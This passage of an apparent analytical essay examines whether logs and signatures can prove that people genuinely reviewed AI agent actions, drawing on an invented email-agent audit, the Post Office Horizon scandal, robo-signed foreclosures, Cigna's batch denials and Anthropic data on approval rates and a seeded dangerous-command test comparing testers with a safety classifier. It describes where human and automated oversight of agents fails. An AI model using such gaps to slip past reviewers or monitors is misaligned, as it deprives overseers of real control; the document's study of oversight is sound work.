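3. "Contradicted" would be wrong for the history in which the claim is true.
4. A sound rule must therefore return "undecidable" for both.

A tamper-evident log alone can't confirm the claim that a person approved every payment above $100,000. In one possible history, the agent made two such payments, and the log contains both with their approvals. In another, the agent also made a third that nobody approved and the company never logged. The two logs are identical, including their hashes, signatures and roots. An outside witness can't tell the histories apart either, because it received only checkpoints of what the company chose to log. Any rule that confirms the claim from this log alone would therefore also confirm it in the second history, where it is false.

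The proof doesn't depend on the auditor's computing power or the strength of the hash function. It also assumes that the company never fabricates entries, which favors the company because fabrication would only make confirmation harder. The same reasoning applies to an approver's state of mind, since careful and careless approvals can leave identical records.

A claim such as "a person approves every email" is much easier to refute than to confirm. One unapproved email refutes it, even if half the other records are missing. The auditor must still show that nobody approved that email, so the record of approvals must be complete for the time when someone could have approved it. To confirm the claim, the auditor must rule out an unapproved email anywhere in the period, which requires an independent record that captures every email.

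### The email case

Zhao and colleagues work through an invented example in which a firm's AI agent summarises documents and emails them. The firm states that "a person approves every external email", which is too vague to check. They replace this with the narrower claim that before the agent sent any email with an attachment outside the firm in March 2026, a signed-in person had approved a permission naming the recipient and the attachment's hash. One permission may cover several documents for the same recipient.

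Three parties keep the records. The agent writes its own log, an authorization server records the permissions, and an email gateway records deliveries. The case goes through five situations:

| Evidence | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Only the agent's settings, which include an approval step | The March claim is undecidable | Settings don't show which emails the agent sent |
| For one email, all three logs agree, and the server recorded a person's approval four seconds before delivery | This email followed the policy | The other March emails still need checking |
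| For another, the agent's chat window recorded a confirmation, but the server's complete log has no permission | The March claim is contradicted | A click in the agent's own interface is not the permission that the policy requires |
| A third has no permission on record, but the server lost its log for that hour | This email is undecidable | The permission may have existed |
| The agent's signed log verifies and has three emails, but the gateway delivered four from the agent's account | The fourth email is undecidable | The agent may have sent it, or a person may have used the same account |

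The second email went to a press address after someone confirmed it in the chat window. That person may well have wanted to send it, and the verdict doesn't imply otherwise. But the firm's policy required a permission from the authorization server, and there was none. The contradiction depends on the server's log being complete. If the server had lost its records for that hour too, the auditor would have had to return "undecidable".

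In the last situation, every cryptographic check on the agent's log succeeds, and only the gateway's count gives the auditor a reason to look further. The count isn't enough for a verdict, because the gateway recorded which account sent the email but not which program. Zhao and colleagues recommend that the gateway record both.

A firm could try to exploit these rules by losing its approval records, since nobody could then prove that an approval was missing. The method addresses this only partly. An "undecidable" result doesn't entitle the firm to its claim, the auditor must name the missing record, and a lost log counts as a record-keeping failure in its own right. Zhao and colleagues leave open whether a customer or regulator should treat missing records as a violation.

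### Finding a second record

The company in the running example has a good second record of its payments, because the bank lists every transfer from the account. The auditor can look in the company's log for an approval of each large transfer on the bank's list, which reveals payments missing from the log. The auditor can also check each approval in the log against the bank's list to find approvals for payments that never went out.

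Refused payments never reach the bank, so an auditor can't use the bank's list to discover that the log omits two earlier refusals of the $2.4 million transfer. The auditor can discover this from the fresh random values in Schrock's format. If the payment system issued three values for this transfer and the approval log accounts for only one, two attempts are missing from the log. This works as long as the people who could edit the approval log can't also edit the payment system's list of issued values.

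The signature counter on the controller's device can give a weaker hint that entries are missing from the log. If the counter jumps from 57 to 60 between two logged approvals, the controller might have signed two refusals in between. But the device may have used the same counter for signing in to other websites, so a gap is only a reason to ask what the other signatures were for.

For agents that use many outside services, Figuera proposes that each service use its own key to sign a receipt for every call it receives. The service encrypts the receipt so that only the agent's owner can read it, then publishes it in a public log with outside witnesses. The agent and its operator can't forge these receipts because they don't have the services' keys. Figuera concedes that an action that calls no service leaves no receipt, that a service might collude with the operator, and that services currently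 have no incentive to take part. A receipt from the bank would show only that the bank received an instruction, so the auditor would still need evidence of the controller's approval.

### The Post Office Horizon case

The British Post Office treated its computer records as proof of what people had done, with disastrous consequences. In about 1999, its branches began using Horizon, an accounting system supplied by ICL and later Fujitsu. Horizon calculated how much cash and stock each branch should have. If a branch had less, the Post Office required the subpostmaster who ran it to pay the difference, and it prosecuted many subpostmasters for theft, fraud or false accounting.

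The Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry's *Final Report Volume 1* (2025) found that faults in the Horizon software had produced losses that were not real. Many hundreds of people were wrongly convicted, and the Post Office wrongly held many thousands responsible for losses. The Inquiry found that the Post Office "maintained the fiction that its data was always accurate" for practically the whole life of the first version of Horizon.

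The finding about remote access comes from an earlier civil case, the High Court's *Bates & Ors v the Post Office Ltd* (2019). The judge found that Fujitsu could insert, edit or delete transaction data in a branch's accounts without the subpostmaster's knowledge. The Court of Appeal's *Hamilton & Others v Post Office Ltd* (2021) quotes his conclusion that a transaction inserted by Fujitsu "would look as though the SPM [subpostmaster] had done it". The commission that referred the convictions to the court noted that some accounts had in fact been changed this way. A Post Office board paper on the High Court judgment recorded that the controls on these abilities were "inadequate".

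People inside the two companies had seen the danger. A 2010 note about a fault affecting some 40 branches proposed that Fujitsu write a correcting value into the branch accounts. It warned that this could raise questions about tampering, and that changing a branch's data without telling the branch could have moral implications.

A tamper-evident log with outside witnesses could have exposed later edits and deletions. It would not have exposed a new transaction that Fujitsu added under a subpostmaster's name, because the log would have accepted it like any other entry. Signatures from a key kept in the branch might have shown the difference, provided that Fujitsu couldn't use the key. Neither measure would have dealt with the software faults, because a faulty program in the branch could have signed its own wrong figures. The High Court identified 25 faults that could affect branch accounts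 and found evidence of lasting effects from 22.

Fujitsu had better evidence in its audit data, which, according to the Court of Appeal, contained a complete and accurate record of every keystroke in the branch. The Post Office had to spend time and money to get this data, so in disputes it relied on management data that the High Court judge called confusing and contradictory. Royal Mail engineers once visited a branch and saw transactions appear that nobody had entered, but Fujitsu still attributed such transactions to operator error.

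The cash in the drawer was a second record, and it didn't match Horizon's. Such a mismatch shows that money is missing or that one of the records is wrong, but not which. The Post Office assumed that Horizon was right and left the subpostmasters to prove otherwise, without giving them the data they needed.

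## Why a proof of participation is not a proof of judgment

Suppose the auditor has the best possible evidence about the $2.4 million transfer: the log is complete and accurate, the phone had a trusted display, and only the controller could have touched the sensor. The auditor knows that the right details were on the screen for about three and a half minutes before the controller approved the payment. To find out whether the controller judged the payment, the auditor first needs to break judgment down into conditions that can be applied to particular cases.

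### Conditions for judgment

A person exercised judgment over an outcome if six conditions were met:

- *Information:* the person had the relevant facts, such as the invoice and the supplier's usual account number.
- *Understanding:* the person knew what approval would set in motion and what could be wrong with it.
- *Time:* the person had long enough to assess this case.
- *Competence:* the person could tell a proper payment from an improper one.
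- *Authority to refuse:* a refusal would have held.
- *Dependence:* the approval followed from the person's assessment and the payment followed from the approval. Had the assessment come out differently, so would the outcome.

A controller who has the information, time, competence and authority can still touch the sensor without looking at the screen. The dependence condition excludes this case. None of the conditions requires the decision to be right, since people can judge carefully and still make mistakes.

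The debate about autonomous weapons includes an idea similar to the dependence condition. Campaigners and governments had called for "meaningful human control" over such weapons without defining it precisely. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) proposed two necessary conditions for it, tracking and tracing. The paper argued that a person's presence in the process is not enough, because the person may lack the information or options to influence it.

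Tracking requires a system to respond to the relevant human reasons and facts, so that it would have acted differently if those reasons or facts had been different. The idea comes from the philosopher Robert Nozick's account of knowledge. In one of the paper's examples, a tennis fan leaves the room during a Wimbledon final between Federer and Nadal. Rain stops play, and the broadcaster shows the previous year's final, which Federer won. The fan returns, takes the replay for the live match, sees Federer win and switches off. Federer then wins the real match too. The fan's belief is true and reasonable, but the fan doesn't know who won, because they would have believed the same thing if Federer had lost the real match.

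Similarly, a controller who approves every payment makes mostly correct approvals, because most payments are legitimate, but would also have approved a payment to a fraudster.

Tracing requires that at least one person who designs or uses the system be in a position to understand both what it can do and that others may hold them responsible for its effects. Suppose an engineer knows that the company's fraud software never checks for changed account numbers, but considers payments the controller's responsibility. The controller accepts that responsibility but assumes that the software checks account numbers. Neither meets the tracing condition, because the same person must have both kinds of understanding.

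Both conditions apply to the whole system, including the people and institutions around it, and neither requires a human decision shortly before each action. A well-designed set of payment rules could therefore be under meaningful human control while the controller sleeps. The auditor is asking a narrower question about one person's assessment of one payment.

In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) argue that an individual supervisor can effectively reduce the risks of an AI system only with the power to change what happens, enough knowledge of the situation, self-control and fitting intentions. They leave competence out of the definition because they regard it as something that helps a person meet these conditions. A supervisor who is badly sleep-deprived, or whose work is so dull that anyone's mind would wander, lacks self-control.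 A controller whom the supplier has bribed lacks fitting intentions. Under the six conditions above, the bribed controller fails on dependence, because they would have approved the invoice whatever it showed.

Sterz and colleagues treat effectiveness as a matter of degree and leave open how much is enough in a given setting. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, a follow-up based on workshops with practitioners, broadly agrees with the four conditions.

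The 2025 paper adds that designers can't stop people with bad intentions from taking the job, but that satisfying work may make good intentions more likely.

Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) questions whether people can meet such conditions at all. It surveys 41 policies and objects that they assume people can oversee algorithms effectively. According to Sterz and colleagues, the resulting proposal is that institutions should have evidence that people can oversee a system before requiring them to do so. For the auditor, the objection means that a job description listing all six conditions is not evidence that the controller met any of them.

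### Three difficult approvers

The time condition has no fixed minimum. A controller who has paid the same supplier every month for years, knows the contract price and recognises the account ending in 4417 may need only two seconds to assess the transfer. Sterz and colleagues count it as a real decision when a supervisor hits a stop button milliseconds before a factory robot would have injured a worker.

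A correct answer doesn't show whether the expert used judgment. That depends on whether the expert would have refused a payment to 9902. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe image-recognition software that seemed to distinguish wolves from huskies but was detecting snow in the background. Similarly, an approver who recognises only the supplier's logo can have a good record until a fraudster copies it.

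Another controller spends ten minutes on the transfer, finds that 9902 is not the supplier's account, and refuses. The finance director releases large payments regardless of refusals, so the money still goes out. This controller assessed the payment well but could not affect the outcome. Sterz and colleagues call such powers "pseudo-options", compare them to a broken stop button, and distinguish them from real options that are merely unattractive. A controller who must explain each refusal to an angry director still has authority if the refusals stop the payments.

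If the director reads the objection and overrules it for a reason, the director has judged the payment with the controller's help. The test also needs adjusting for group decisions. When a board votes five to nothing, no single member's vote changed the result, so the test should be whether the outcome depended on the members' assessments taken together.

Philosophers disagree about whether a person without real power can be responsible for approving. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven build on Fischer and Ravizza's theory, in which responsibility depends on whether the process behind a person's act responds to reasons, not on whether the person could have brought about a different result. On that view, a controller might be responsible for a considered approval even if the company would have paid anyway. Sterz and colleagues make causal power a condition of responsibility. The auditor doesn't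 need to resolve this disagreement, because a person has judgment over an outcome only if their assessment could affect it.

Pseudo-options may also change how people see their own role. In *Don't blame me* (2026), an experiment involving a drone crash, participants without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable than those with one and saw a weaker causal link between themselves and the crash.

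**A person who copies an AI's verdict.** A third controller sees an AI system's verdict, "approve" or "refuse", next to each payment and always follows it. The controller has full authority, and the payment depends on the controller's touch, but the touch depends only on the AI's verdict. Sterz and colleagues discuss this tendency as automation bias, in which people use a machine's output instead of looking for information themselves. It is especially likely when the machine is usually right, because people can then reasonably turn their attention elsewhere.

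Relying on a machine can be a considered choice. If the controller spent a week testing the AI and learned where it fails, they exercised judgment about the tool, though not about this transfer. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven make a related point about someone who knowingly settles an important matter by tossing a coin. That person is responsible for the result and can't blame the coin, but nobody has assessed the options.

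A controller who checks the invoice independently and agrees with the AI leaves the same record as one who only passes on the AI's answer. A company can tell the two apart more easily if it asks for the controller's view before showing the AI's, though the controller could still consult a different AI first. Sterz and colleagues discuss asking in this order as a way to stop the AI's answer from influencing the person.

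### The identical-transcript argument

The three cases all turn on facts that a signed approval doesn't contain. The general argument runs as follows:

1. The verifier has only a transcript, meaning the signatures, attestations, log entries and other data that the system recorded about the approval.
2. The transcript records outward acts and their times, such as opening the request, scrolling and touching the sensor.
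3. An approver who does not judge the case can perform the same acts at the same times as one who does.
4. Two histories can therefore produce the same transcript, with judgment in one and none in the other.
5. A rule that reads only the transcript must give the same verdict on both, so if it certifies judgment in the first history, it wrongly does so in the second.

The last two steps have the same form as the proof that a log cannot confirm its own completeness, and stronger signatures would not help here either. A rule that never certifies judgment avoids the error, but it is useless to the auditor.

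The argument depends mostly on the third premise, which is a claim about people. The premise is hard to deny for a single touch. One controller might compare the account number with the contract before touching the sensor, while another looks at the screen for just as long, thinking about something else, and touches the sensor at the same moment. Longer transcripts are harder to imitate, which is why most of the objections below are proposals to record more.

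A second version of the argument requires no assumptions about minds. Suppose the controllers at two companies assess every payment carefully and, for one month, find no reason to refuse any. At the first company, a refusal would stop the payment, while at the second, the software would ignore it. The month's transcripts can be identical because no controller refused. Even with a perfect recording of the controllers' thoughts, an auditor couldn't tell at which company a refusal would have stopped a payment. To find out, the auditor has to test the payment software.

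Zhao and colleagues reach a compatible conclusion from auditing practice. They specify the records that would settle whether a person approves every external transmission, but say that even those records would not show what the approver understood.

### Does signing make people careful?

Lawyers have long expected formalities to do more than leave evidence. In common-law countries, courts generally enforce a promise only if the other side gives something in return, called consideration. Reasons for this rule include that testimony about a bare promise may be mistaken or false, and that people often make such promises impulsively, as Lon Fuller discussed in "Consideration and Form" (1941), excerpted in Open Casebook's *Formalism in Our Law of Contracts*. Fuller observed that a formality such as a seal addresses both problems. CALI's *Bargain or Gift?*, a chapter of a contracts casebook, calls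 the corresponding functions evidentiary and cautionary, and lists two others.

A signature is probably some evidence of thought when signing is rare and solemn, as when someone signs a will in front of witnesses. The formality is supposed to make the signer stop and think, but the signature looks the same when it fails to. Morris Cohen, whose 1933 essay appears in the same collection, defended ceremonies but noted that psychologically "they are habits". A controller who touches a sensor thirty times a day may do it out of habit, without stopping to think.

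An electronic signature may also feel less serious than a handwritten one. *The Signature in Law*, a legal history, suggests that it gives a weaker sense of the signer's involvement, and cites research by Eileen Chou. Her paper *What's in a name?* (2015) reports seven studies in which common types of e-signature failed to curb dishonesty. Personalised PINs that had a special meaning for the user were an exception, with almost the same influence as a handwritten signature, according to the University of Virginia's Batten School, where Chou worked. These studies measured honesty, not how carefully people review what they sign, so they are only indirect evidence about approvals. Still, they give a company reason not to assume that people will be as cautious with a fingerprint prompt as with a handwritten signature.

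### Would more data settle the matter?

A company could record how long the request was open, how far the controller scrolled and where they looked. This data can reveal some approvals made without judgment. Someone who approves an unfamiliar forty-page contract after two seconds has not read it, and a controller who never looked at the account number did not check it on that screen.

The data are less useful for confirming judgment. The screen may stay open while the controller takes a phone call, and the controller can look at a number without comparing it with anything. Judging by reading time also penalizes an expert who needs only two seconds. If the company starts to reject fast approvals, busy controllers can learn to open a request, wait a minute and then touch the sensor.

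Written reasons can show more because they can refer to the case. Suppose the controller adds, "Amount matches the June contract, account confirmed with the supplier." But an AI system, or a controller who has checked nothing, can quickly write this sentence from the request alone. Requiring reasons can also distort decisions. Sterz and colleagues warn that people who must file a report after overriding a system may let its output stand when they have no good explanation ready. If the company requires reasons only for refusals, approving becomes easier than refusing.

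A reason is stronger evidence when it contains something the approver could have learned only by checking. If the controller writes that Maria in the supplier's accounts office confirmed the number at 17:22, the auditor can ask Maria, a witness outside the transcript. But an assistant may have made the call, or the controller may have approved for some other reason.

Before accepting the approval, the phone could require the answer to a hard question instead of just a touch, such as which of three invoices the payment settles. A correct answer would show that some person or program could solve the problem but, as with forwarded CAPTCHAs, not that it was the right person. Gummadi and colleagues also noted that websites tend to let one CAPTCHA answer cover many later actions. For example, once a person has solved a puzzle to open an email account, a bot can send any number of messages from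 it. Similarly, a company that tests its controllers every January and accepts their approvals for the rest of the year is relying on one test to cover many later decisions.

The question about invoices at least concerns the case at hand, but a controller can match the invoice correctly and still approve the payment without considering whether the company owes the money. The answer shows that the controller has an ability, while judgment requires the controller to use that ability to decide whether to approve the payment.

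### Responsibility for what one signed

The law may hold people to documents they signed without reading. *The Signature in Law* describes a signature's primary purpose as providing evidence that the signer adopts the document's contents and agrees to be bound by them. It also describes a protective function, which lets the recipient assume that the signer gave the document their full attention. Recipients need an assumption like this because a supplier can't ask every customer to show that they read the contract.

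The assumption that a signer has read the text allocates risk. If the controller signs without looking, it makes the company bear the loss and perhaps determines whom the company may discipline. It doesn't show what the controller was thinking. An auditor who relied on it could not distinguish a controller who read the text carefully from one who signed without paying attention.

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven add a moral objection. Some forms of legal responsibility require only a causal connection, but others, typically in criminal law, also require knowledge, intention and opportunity. Holding people responsible in the stricter sense when they lacked the corresponding control may be unfair, and courts may find such responsibility difficult to enforce. An approver who had no time and no effective power to refuse could be blamed for a decision that others had already made.

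### Proofs of knowledge

Cryptographers can prove that someone knows a secret, but not that someone judged a payment. Schnorr's protocol is a standard example of a proof of knowledge. In a version with small numbers, everyone knows the numbers 2 and 23. The prover has a secret number, 7, and publishes 13, the remainder after dividing 2⁷ = 128 by 23. With numbers of realistic size, finding the secret from the published number is infeasible.

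1. The prover picks a random number, say 5, and sends the remainder of 2⁵ = 32, which is 9.
2. The verifier sends back a random challenge, say 3.
3. The prover computes 5 + 3 × 7 = 26, divides by 11 and sends the remainder, 4. The divisor is 11 because the remainders of the powers of 2 repeat every 11 steps.
4. The verifier checks that 2⁴ and 9 × 13³ leave the same remainder when divided by 23. Both leave 16.

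Now suppose someone could rewind the prover to the end of step 1 and send the challenge 5 instead. The prover would compute 5 + 5 × 7 = 40 and answer 7. Subtracting the two answers removes the random number:

(5 − 3) × secret ≡ 7 − 4 (mod 11)

Twice the secret must therefore leave a remainder of 3 when divided by 11, and the only number from 0 to 10 that fits is 7. Any prover that can answer both challenges could, in effect, compute the secret. Cryptographers therefore define a prover as knowing the secret if an efficient procedure can extract it by running and rewinding the prover.

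The protocol is also zero-knowledge for a verifier who picks challenges at random. Such a verifier learns nothing about the secret except that the prover knows it, because anyone can produce a convincing transcript without the secret. A forger first chooses the answer 4 and the challenge 3, then works backwards to the opening message 9. This transcript is identical to the honest one, so a saved copy proves nothing to an outsider. The verifier in the live exchange is convinced because the prover sent 9 before learning the challenge. Signatures based on this protocol derive the challenge from a hash, which lets an auditor check them later.

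Judgment has no comparable definition. A calculation can show whether a candidate secret produces 13, but no equation can test whether something extracted from a person is a judgment. The verdict "approve" would not show judgment, since a coin toss can produce it, and neither would a list of good reasons, which the person may have copied from a machine.

Extraction also shows what information a prover has available, but not whether the prover used it. The controller may know that the supplier's account ends in 4417 and still approve a payment to an account ending in 9902 without looking. The definition of knowledge covers programs as well as people. A program that stores the number 7 knows the secret as well as a person does, and a person with a program at hand counts as one prover, so the proof cannot show what the person contributed, which is what the auditor wants to know.

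Finally, nobody can rerun a controller's decision. An ideal test would return the controller to 17:21, change the account number and see whether the answer changed. A company can instead give the controller other cases on other days, which provides probabilistic evidence of how the controller usually works.

Zero-knowledge proofs can still help verify the facts behind a decision. A company could prove, for instance, that the account in the payment order matches the one in a signed contract without revealing the contract. The auditor would then know that the payment passed a check a careful controller would have made, but software could make that check without anyone involved.

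### Judgment without a signature

A person can also judge a case without signing anything. The controller might read the request, decide that the invoice looks wrong and let the approval expire. A colleague might find a problem with the supplier and tell the agent's operator to remove the payment before any request reaches the controller. In a small firm, the owner might study the contract and tell an assistant to touch the sensor. The signed record would then show the assistant's participation but not the owner's judgment.

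An auditor may draw different conclusions from a missing record depending on what the system required. In Schrock's discussion of receipts, an agent can add an optional note explaining why it asked a person. If the note is missing, the auditor may conclude only that nobody filled it in, and may not infer that the agent considered the payment routine. If the policy requires a signed approval and the payment has no valid receipt, Schrock treats the absence as evidence that the payment bypassed the control. The missing receipt shows that the company broke its procedure, but someone may still have considered the payment carefully.

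The impossibility argument is similarly limited, since it rules out only certifying judgment from the transcript alone. The auditor can still gather other evidence and reach a conclusion that is less than certain, as courts do when they decide what a person knew or intended. If the controller recalls phoning the supplier at 17:22 about the account number, and the supplier's phone records and the person who answered both confirm it, the auditor has good reason to believe that the controller assessed the payment.

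## Approvals given without review: cases and experiments

Careful and careless approvers can leave identical records, so evidence that people signed without reviewing usually has to come from other sources. In one large American case, mortgage employees described their work under oath, and in another, journalists obtained an insurer's internal spreadsheets.

### Robo-signed foreclosure affidavits

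A US mortgage company seeking to foreclose on a house through the courts typically files an affidavit, a written statement whose signer swears to know the facts personally. In the summer of 2010, employees of GMAC Mortgage, JPMorgan Chase and Wells Fargo had to testify about such documents in disputed foreclosures. The Congressional Research Service's *"Robo-Signing" and Other Alleged Documentation Problems in Judicial and Nonjudicial Foreclosure Processes* describes the practice that came to light, in which a few people signed very large numbers of affidavits and other legal documents.

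Jeffrey Stephan, who led a document team at GMAC, testified that he signed 6,000 to 8,000 foreclosure documents a month, and possibly 10,000. ABA Journal's *Ally Employee's Admission Could Pave Way to Nationwide Foreclosure Challenges* reported that his job was to read the documents for accuracy and legal justification. According to depositions collected by ProPublica, neither he nor his team verified the information in the affidavits. He also signed them without a notary present, although courts require one before accepting an affidavit as evidence.

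His own testimony proved that he skipped the reading. The volume alone would not have been enough, because an expert might check a simple form in a minute. A month of 21 eight-hour working days has 10,080 minutes, so even at 10,000 documents he had about a minute for each if he did nothing else.

Beth Ann Cottrell of Chase gave a different account. She said she had no personal knowledge of the facts in the documents she signed, but had "personal knowledge that my staff has personal knowledge". If her staff did check the loans, somebody at the bank assessed each case. But the affidavit attributed their knowledge to her, and a judge who questioned her about a particular loan would have learned nothing about it.

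Suppose GMAC had given Stephan a phone with an attested key, a fingerprint sensor and a trusted display, and had logged every signature with an outside witness. Every signature would have verified, and the record would have correctly shown that he personally signed each of these exact affidavits, and roughly when. It would not have shown whether he had compared an affidavit with the loan file. Unlike the Bybit signers, whose screens misled them, he could have read accurate documents and didn't. The record might have exposed the problem with the notary, because a notary's signature several hours after his would have given a court reason to doubt that the two had met.

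GMAC halted evictions in 23 states. In its announcement, reprinted in National Mortgage Professional's *GMAC Apologizes for Actions of Robo-Signer* (2010), GMAC stressed that a foreclosure starts only after many months of missed payments and failed attempts to avoid it. Many of the borrowers probably were in default, since an unchecked affidavit can still be correct. But the courts relied on a sworn statement that someone knew the facts, and that statement was false even when the debt was real. In 2012, GMAC's parent company and four other large mortgage servicers reached a settlement worth about $25 billion with the federal government and 49 states over this and other foreclosure abuses.

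### Cigna's batch denials

In 2023, ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported that doctors at Cigna, one of the largest US health insurers, were rejecting claims in bulk. Cigna calls the process PxDx, short for "procedure to diagnosis". It works as follows:

1. A patient's doctor bills Cigna for a test and gives a code for the diagnosis.
2. Software checks whether the diagnosis is on Cigna's list of accepted reasons for that test.
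3. If it is, Cigna pays automatically.
4. If it isn't, the claim goes to one of Cigna's medical directors, who are doctors, and the director signs a denial.

Internal documents showed that Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. That comes to 100 hours of work for all of them together:

300,000 × 1.2 seconds = 360,000 seconds = 100 hours

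A former Cigna doctor told the reporters, "We literally click and submit", and said 50 denials took about ten seconds. Other former employees said the directors did not see patient records.

The pace is much stronger evidence here than it was for Stephan. One director denied 121,000 claims in January and February 2022. Spending one minute on each claim would have taken about 2,017 hours, but those two months contained only 1,416, including nights and weekends. If the director had signed each denial with a personal key and an outside witness had confirmed the times, an auditor could have ruled out that the director read every file for even one minute.

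The signatures would all have been valid. Each could have covered one exact claim and shown that a licensed doctor touched the device. A complete log from the separate system that stores patient records would also have shown whether the director opened a file before signing. The auditor would still have needed other evidence to confirm that a director who opened the file had considered it.

Cigna told the reporters that it was "incorrect" to say its doctors rejected claims without examining them. Its website states that PxDx covers only about 50 low-cost tests and procedures, that it applies after the patient has been treated, and that medical directors review claims whose codes don't match. The website also states that 94% of claims in the process are paid automatically. If that share held in the two months the reporters examined, the 300,000 denials would have been 6% of about five million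 claims, so the reporters' figures and Cigna's could both be accurate. No doctor had to sign the automatic payments, so the 94% figure doesn't show how carefully the directors handled the other claims.

People did exercise judgment when they decided which diagnoses justify which tests. For vitamin D tests, for example, Cigna says it accepts more than 200 diagnosis codes. The list resembles a standing authorization because somebody assessed a class of cases in advance. But a doctor's signature on a denial letter suggests that a doctor also assessed the individual patient's case.

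### What the court has decided about PxDx

Several patients sued Cigna in July 2023. Their insurance plans promised that a medical director would decide whether a treatment was medically necessary. Cigna argued that it had kept this promise, since the patients' complaint described doctors using the system. Judge Dale Drozd of the US District Court for the Eastern District of California disagreed in his *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025). He found that letting an algorithm decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button" conflicted with the plain language of the plan. He added that doctors who spent 1.2 seconds on each request, as the patients alleged, could not even oversee the algorithm.

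The ruling distinguishes participation from judgment, but it doesn't establish what Cigna's doctors did. At that stage of a lawsuit, a judge generally has to treat the complaint's factual allegations as true and decide only whether the alleged conduct would break the law. The judge also dismissed part of the case, with permission to amend it, because the patients had not identified the plan terms that entitled them to payment for their particular treatments.

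Three of the six patients, including the first-named plaintiff, could not challenge PxDx at all. A Cigna medical officer stated that every PxDx denial produces a separate letter and that no such letters existed for these three. The patients alleged that Cigna often failed to disclose its use of PxDx but offered no evidence, so the judge accepted Cigna's account. His conclusion depends on Cigna's letters being complete. An auditor makes the same assumption about a log when taking a missing entry to mean that nothing happened.

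In its answer to the complaint, Cigna (2025) denied that PxDx is an "algorithm" but admitted using it to determine whether certain services were medically necessary. In August 2026, both sides filed a *Joint Stipulation* (2026) asking for more time. By then Cigna had produced nearly 2.1 million pages of documents, and several of its employees had testified. The parties were coordinating this testimony with another class action about PxDx, in Connecticut. An earlier order had set the California trial for November 2027.

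### How often people approve AI agents' actions

Claude Code, a programming agent made by the AI company Anthropic, can ask its user for permission before it runs a command or changes a file. Users accepted 93% of these requests according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, and 97% according to the company's later *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). But the same users rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented for whole tasks.

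Anthropic published the second set of figures to explain why it was replacing most permission requests with an automated check called auto mode, so it had an interest in showing that people review badly. It argues that a 97% approval rate suggests many users click reflexively, but acknowledges that most requests are probably for safe, routine commands.

Many users also turn off some or all approval requests. As of June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that lets the tool run some shell commands without asking. Shell commands are text commands that control a computer. Anthropic reports that 5% allowed any shell command and another 43% allowed a program such as Python, which can do almost anything a shell command can. The share of users with such rules was growing by about 5 percentage points every five weeks. Also, 62% had either used a mode that skips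 permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with the checks off.

A rule of this kind authorizes commands in advance, so an auditor who counted each command it allowed as individually approved would greatly overstate how much people had reviewed.

These figures describe all users at a given time. They show that permissive settings are spreading, but not how one person's habits change with experience, because the users in June may not be the same people as those in April.

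### What an approval rate can show

A high approval rate is hard to interpret without knowing how many requests deserved refusal. Suppose that 2% of the requests sent to the controller are bad and that each request is bad or good independently of the others. A perfect reviewer then approves 98% on average, and a reflexive one approves 100%. The chance that a batch of 100 requests contains no bad one is:

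0.98¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.13

In about 13% of batches, then, the perfect reviewer has nothing to refuse and leaves the same record of 100 approvals as the reflexive one. The comparison becomes harder still with two other kinds of reviewer:

| Reviewer | Share of bad requests refused | Average approval rate | Chance of no refusal in 100 requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses every bad request and no good one | 100% | 98% | 13% |
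| Refuses one bad request in ten and no good one | 10% | 99.8% | 82% |
| Refuses 2% of requests at random | 2% | 98% | 13% |
| Approves everything | 0% | 100% | 100% |

If 2% of requests are bad, a perfect reviewer and one who refuses 2% of requests at random have the same approval rate, but the random reviewer approves 98% of the bad requests. An auditor can't distinguish the two by counting refusals and has to check whether the refused requests were bad.

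Longer records help, but only if the auditor knows the share of bad requests. At 2%, the chance that a run contains no bad request falls below 1% after 228 requests:

0.98²²⁸ ≈ 0.01

A controller who has approved 228 requests in a row has therefore almost certainly missed something. But if only one request in a thousand is bad, a perfect reviewer would also approve 228 in a row about 80% of the time, so the run would be weak evidence of a missed request. The auditor can't estimate the share of bad requests from the reviewer's own decisions, because those decisions are what the auditor is checking.

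The 97% approval rate for Claude Code's permission requests doesn't prove that users approved them without review. If about 3% of the requests deserved refusal, perfect reviewers would have the same approval rate. Users rejected 39% of plans, so they do object to some things, but they may have preferred another design rather than found a danger. The rejection rate also doesn't show how many bad plans they accepted.

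### An experiment with 1,053 testers

Measuring review directly requires knowing which requests are bad. Anthropic had a research vendor hire 1,053 professional testers for a coding study. The testers worked in an environment built for the study and knew they were being evaluated, but not what the study measured. Partway through each session, the text of one permission request changed to a clearly dangerous command. This was a seeded test, a case with a known correct answer placed among ordinary ones. The computer never ran the command, so approving it did no harm.

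Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused the command, and the other 910 approved it. If those 910 had used signing keys with a trusted display, the auditor would have had 910 valid signatures on the exact text of a dangerous command, each with good evidence that a person was present.

Anthropic also gave the same commands to auto mode's classifier, an AI model that decides whether to block an action. It blocked 937, or 89%. Anthropic reports the totals and the number of commands that only the person or only the classifier stopped, and the remaining numbers follow by subtraction:

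| | Tester refused | Tester approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier blocked | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Classifier allowed | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

Requiring approval from both the classifier and a person would have stopped 943 commands in this experiment, compared with 937 for the classifier alone. The testers caught only 6 of the 116 commands that the classifier missed, or about 5%, so the human approval would have added very little protection.

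The comparison leaves out false alarms. A reviewer who refused everything would have caught all 1,053 commands but made work impossible. In a separate test on 10,000 real actions by agents inside the company, Anthropic found that an earlier version of the classifier wrongly blocked 0.4% of harmless actions. Anthropic gives no false-alarm rate for the testers.

The testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session, but only about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more requests. The classifier's performance did not change. The testers may have stopped reading after many harmless requests, but tiredness could also explain the drop. Anthropic doesn't state whether testers saw the dangerous command at a random point. If they didn't, the drop could also reflect differences between the testers who reached 50 requests and those who didn't.

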